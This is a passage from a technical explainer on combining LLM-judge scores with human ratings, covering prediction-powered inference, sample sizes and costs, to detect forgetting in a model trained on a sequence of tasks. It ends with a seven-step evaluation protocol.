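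The corrected win rate can also be less precise than one based on human ratings alone, even when the judge is fairly good. Suppose the judge in the first example, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, is used with human ratings of 200 of the first checkpoint's comparisons. With unlimited judge scores, the corrected win rate would still have a standard error of about 4.1 points. Averaging only the 200 human ratings would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

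Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats plain human rating. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and higher still when the true win rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier. In their main Chatbot Arena test, the correction removed most of the bias from the win rates of six models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to reveal a five-point loss.

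### Prediction-powered inference

Throwing away either the human ratings or the judge scores wastes information. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. To estimate a change between two checkpoints, the judge scores both checkpoints' answers to all N prompts, and people rate both answers to a random sample of n of them:

estimated change = mean judge change over all N prompts + mean of (human change − judge change) over the n rated prompts

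The second part estimates the correction to the judge's measured change, which equals the change in the judge's error in the error identity, with its sign reversed. Researchers can estimate this correction without knowing whether length, position or family resemblance caused the error. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) reports an independent check in which the method's confidence intervals had their stated coverage.

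This is an advantage over corrections that target one bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting a judge for length lowered its recall of the two best of seven answers from 0.58 to 0.52. The longer answers did rank higher by the test's standard, so the correction removed useful information. Human ratings of the same answers would have shown little to correct.

Let H be the human change on a prompt and G the judge's change. If the rated prompts are a random sample of all the prompts, the variance of the estimate is

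variance = Var(H)/N + (1/n − 1/N) × Var(H − G)

The first term would remain even if people rated every prompt, because the prompts are a sample of what users might ask. The second term comes from having people rate only some of the prompts, and it is small if changes in the judge's scores closely follow changes in the human ratings.

For example, suppose a policy's true win rate on an old task falls from 60% to 55%. Wins become losses on 15% of all prompts, and losses become wins on 10%. The judge's error rates are the same as before, including the fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.70, and its errors on the two answers are independent. The judge then reports a slight improvement, with the observed win rate rising from 59% to just over 60%.

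The judge scores 3,000 prompts and finds a change of +0.01. People rate a random 640 of them and find a change of −0.06, while the judge's change on the same 640 is −0.01. The formula gives 0.01 + (−0.06 + 0.01) = −0.04. The judge's scores suggest that the sample was 0.02 less favourable to the later checkpoint than the full set of prompts, so the method raises the human result by that amount.

A full adjustment is too much here because the judge is noisy. Its errors enter twice, once for each checkpoint, and Var(H − G) is 0.35, larger than the 0.25 for the human changes alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the adjustment a weight w:

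estimated change = mean human change + w × (mean judge change over all prompts − mean judge change over rated prompts)

With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human ratings, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is the covariance of H and G divided by the variance of G, which is about 0.37 in this example.

| Method | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
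| Human ratings only | −0.060 | 0.020 |
| Prediction-powered, full adjustment | −0.040 | 0.023 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | −0.053 | 0.018 |

The weighted version is essentially never worse than either of the others. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human ratings. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also compared this family of methods with the error-rate correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, and identified conditions under which this family is strictly more precise.

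In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. A second judge gave almost the same overestimate, 13.7 points. Both calculations used the same labelled questions, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

Prediction-powered inference also needs new ratings for each checkpoint, because the gap between the judge's win rate and the true one can change even when the judge's error rates do not. Suppose the true win rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.85 and 0.80. The judge's observed rate falls from 0.59, which is one point too low, to 0.525, which is 2.5 points too high. Correcting the later score with the old one-point gap would give 0.535 and miss about a third of the loss. The error-rate formula would give the right answer in this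 case, as Lee and colleagues point out, but it fails when the error rates change. New ratings from a random sample of the prompts protect against both problems.

The sample must also be random. If researchers have people rate only the prompts on which the judge's confidence was low, the average difference between human and judge scores will not apply to the rest.

### How much human work a judge can save

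The number of human ratings saved depends on the correlation between human and judge verdicts. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), if the judge scores many more prompts than people do, the number of ratings needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half of the ratings. For the judge in the example, the squared correlation is 0.42 at the first checkpoint and 0.31 at the later one, so the judge saves fewer ratings as its specificity declines.

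Dorner and colleagues found that when the judge is no better at a task than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judge scores are available. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, reductions of more than half were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. This limit matters less to someone who trains a small policy and judges it with a large model than to developers whose own model is among the strongest.

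A judge weaker than the policy can reverse the ranking of checkpoints. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every checkpoint is right wherever the judge is right. A checkpoint that corrects more of the judge's mistakes then disagrees with it more often and scores lower, so an improving policy would appear to forget. Dorner and colleagues prove the reversal for the general case of two possible answers.

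### How many ratings a study needs

Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the number of independent ratings for each checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true win rates. For a fall from 60% to 55%, this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 ratings per checkpoint and 3,060 in total.

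Using the same prompts for both checkpoints reduces this number, because some prompts are hard for any version of the policy and these differences in difficulty cancel. The term in square brackets becomes the share of prompts on which the human verdict differs between checkpoints, minus the square of the change. People need to rate about 780 prompts if 25% of the verdicts differ, as in the example, and about 460 if 15% differ, with 10% lost and 5% gained.

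The table compares designs for the example, with 25% of verdicts differing and judge scores for an unlimited number of prompts.

| Design | Prompts rated per checkpoint | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, people only | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| Different prompts, people and judge | 970 | 1,940 |
| Same prompts, people only | 780 | 1,550 |
| Same prompts, people and judge | 600 | 1,210 |

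Pairing the prompts saves more than the judge does. It also reduces the judge's contribution from 36% to 22%, because the judge now has to detect which answers changed from a win to a loss. In this example, the squared correlation between changes in the human ratings and changes in the judge's scores is only 0.22. It would be higher if the judge tended to make the same mistake about both answers to a prompt, because that mistake would cancel.

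Test sets are also limited in size. If the judge scores 3,000 prompts, people have to rate about 640. If it scores 1,000, the number of test prompts per task in the COPR experiments, people have to rate about 730, so the judge saves them hardly any work. Adding prompts is easy if the researchers have a supply of them, so enlarging the test set is usually a better use of effort than slightly improving the judge.

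With 100 human ratings per checkpoint on different prompts, a study can reliably detect only a fall of about 19 points or more, such as from 60% to 41%. Its chance of detecting the five-point fall is about 11%. If the checkpoints are rated on the same 100 prompts, the study can reliably detect a fall of about 13 points, or about 12 if it also uses judge scores. The human evaluation of CPPO covered 100 posts. These figures don't apply to it exactly, because it used graded scores instead of wins, but a sample of that size is suitable for finding severe forgetting and too small to rule out a mild loss.

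### A protocol for three tasks

The procedure below is for the sequence of questions, summaries and film reviews. It is designed to detect a five-point fall in the win rate on either of the first two tasks.

1. **Fix the test before training.** Choose 3,000 prompts for each task, and set aside any on which the later training is meant to change the preferred answer. Pick a fixed opponent about as strong as the policy, and save its answers. Decide in advance that a tie counts as half a win.
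2. **Save everything.** Keep the starting model and the checkpoint from the end of each stage. Have each checkpoint answer the prompts for every task it has learned so far, under the same settings, and store the text. This fills the six entries of the score table with 18,000 answers.
3. **Score all the answers in one run.** Use one judge, preferably an open model, with fixed instructions, after the last stage has finished. The judge compares each answer with the opponent's in both orders, which takes 36,000 judgements.
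4. **Draw the human sample at random.** Select 640 prompts per task before anyone looks at the judge's scores, and use the same prompts for every checkpoint. That makes 3,840 ratings.
5. **Keep the raters blind.** Raters see the checkpoint's answer and the opponent's in random order. They don't know which system wrote which, and they never see the judge's verdict. A second person rates 100 of the prompts for each task again, to measure how far people agree.
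6. **Combine the scores task by task.** Calculate the change on each old task with the weighted prediction-powered formula. To get a confidence interval, draw prompts at random with replacement thousands of times, keep all the scores for a prompt together, and repeat the calculation each time.
7. **Publish the individual items.** For each prompt, release the answers, their lengths, both of the judge's verdicts and the human ratings.

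Scoring in a single run matters because the judge can change between stages of training. Zheng and colleagues expected single-answer grades to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, which is also a reason to use a fixed opponent. Verdicts can also vary randomly within a run. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that GPT-4o mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at a common randomness setting, so researchers should run the judge at the lowest setting and save its verdicts instead of regenerating them.

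One person should rate all the checkpoints' answers to a given prompt, ideally on different days. If different people rate them, ordinary disagreement between raters will make many verdicts differ even where the policy hasn't changed. People disagreed often enough on MT-Bench that this disagreement alone could push the share of differing verdicts above the 25% that the sample size assumes. A pilot with about 50 prompts would roughly estimate the real share before the researchers settle on a sample size.

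The formula for combining the scores accepts half-wins and graded ratings without modification, whereas the simple error-rate correction needs each verdict to be a win or a loss. The error rates are still worth reporting, and Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index for each model, with confidence intervals, along with the difference between the indices. Reports should also state whether a score is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. If the judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable result.

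Item-level data let other researchers check all of this, and make it possible to count lost and gained answers separately and to apply other methods later. For instance, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a maximum-likelihood method that includes the judge's error rates and can let them differ between groups of responses. A single pair of error rates would hide such differences, for example if a judge were reliable on short answers and unreliable on long ones.

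### Cost and remaining weaknesses

Human ratings account for most of the cost. *JudgeLM* (2023) put the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgements at about $4,000, or four cents each. At that price, 36,000 judgements would cost about $1,440, though current prices differ and an open judge has its own computing costs. The protocol needs 4,440 human ratings, including the second ratings. If each takes three minutes and raters earn $25 an hour, the ratings would take 222 hours and cost $5,550. Ratings by doctors or lawyers would cost far more.

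The total of about $7,000 covers one training run of one method. Forgetting varies between runs, and rating more answers from the same run doesn't reduce that variation. Comparing two methods with three runs each would cost about $42,000. Researchers who can't afford this could aim to detect larger losses. Detecting a ten-point fall with human ratings alone takes about 190 paired prompts, a quarter of the number needed for a five-point fall.

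They could also test the average over the two old tasks instead of testing each task separately. With 640 rated prompts per task, the protocol can detect an average fall of about 3.5 points in BWT. But a loss on questions and a gain on summaries would cancel out in that average, as they seem to have done for RRHF.

The protocol treats human ratings as the truth, so if later training makes wrong answers more convincing, the correction will move the judge's scores towards the raters' mistakes. For factual questions, programs or experts with enough time should check the answers in part of the sample.

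A sample of 640 prompts can easily miss rare failures, so finding them requires a separate search. People could read every answer among the full 3,000 that the judge flags as harmful. They would have to report those findings separately, because flagged answers are not a random sample, and they would still miss any failures the judge did not flag.

Extending the study is also difficult. If the developers add a fourth task a year later, the new checkpoint needs its own human ratings, and the original raters may have left. *EuroExec* (2026), an evaluation of language models on executives' decisions, likewise notes that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers and that adding newer models becomes less feasible once the original experts are unavailable. New raters may be stricter than the old ones. As with a change of judge, the developers can check this by having the new raters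 blindly grade stored answers from earlier checkpoints, mixed in with the new answers.
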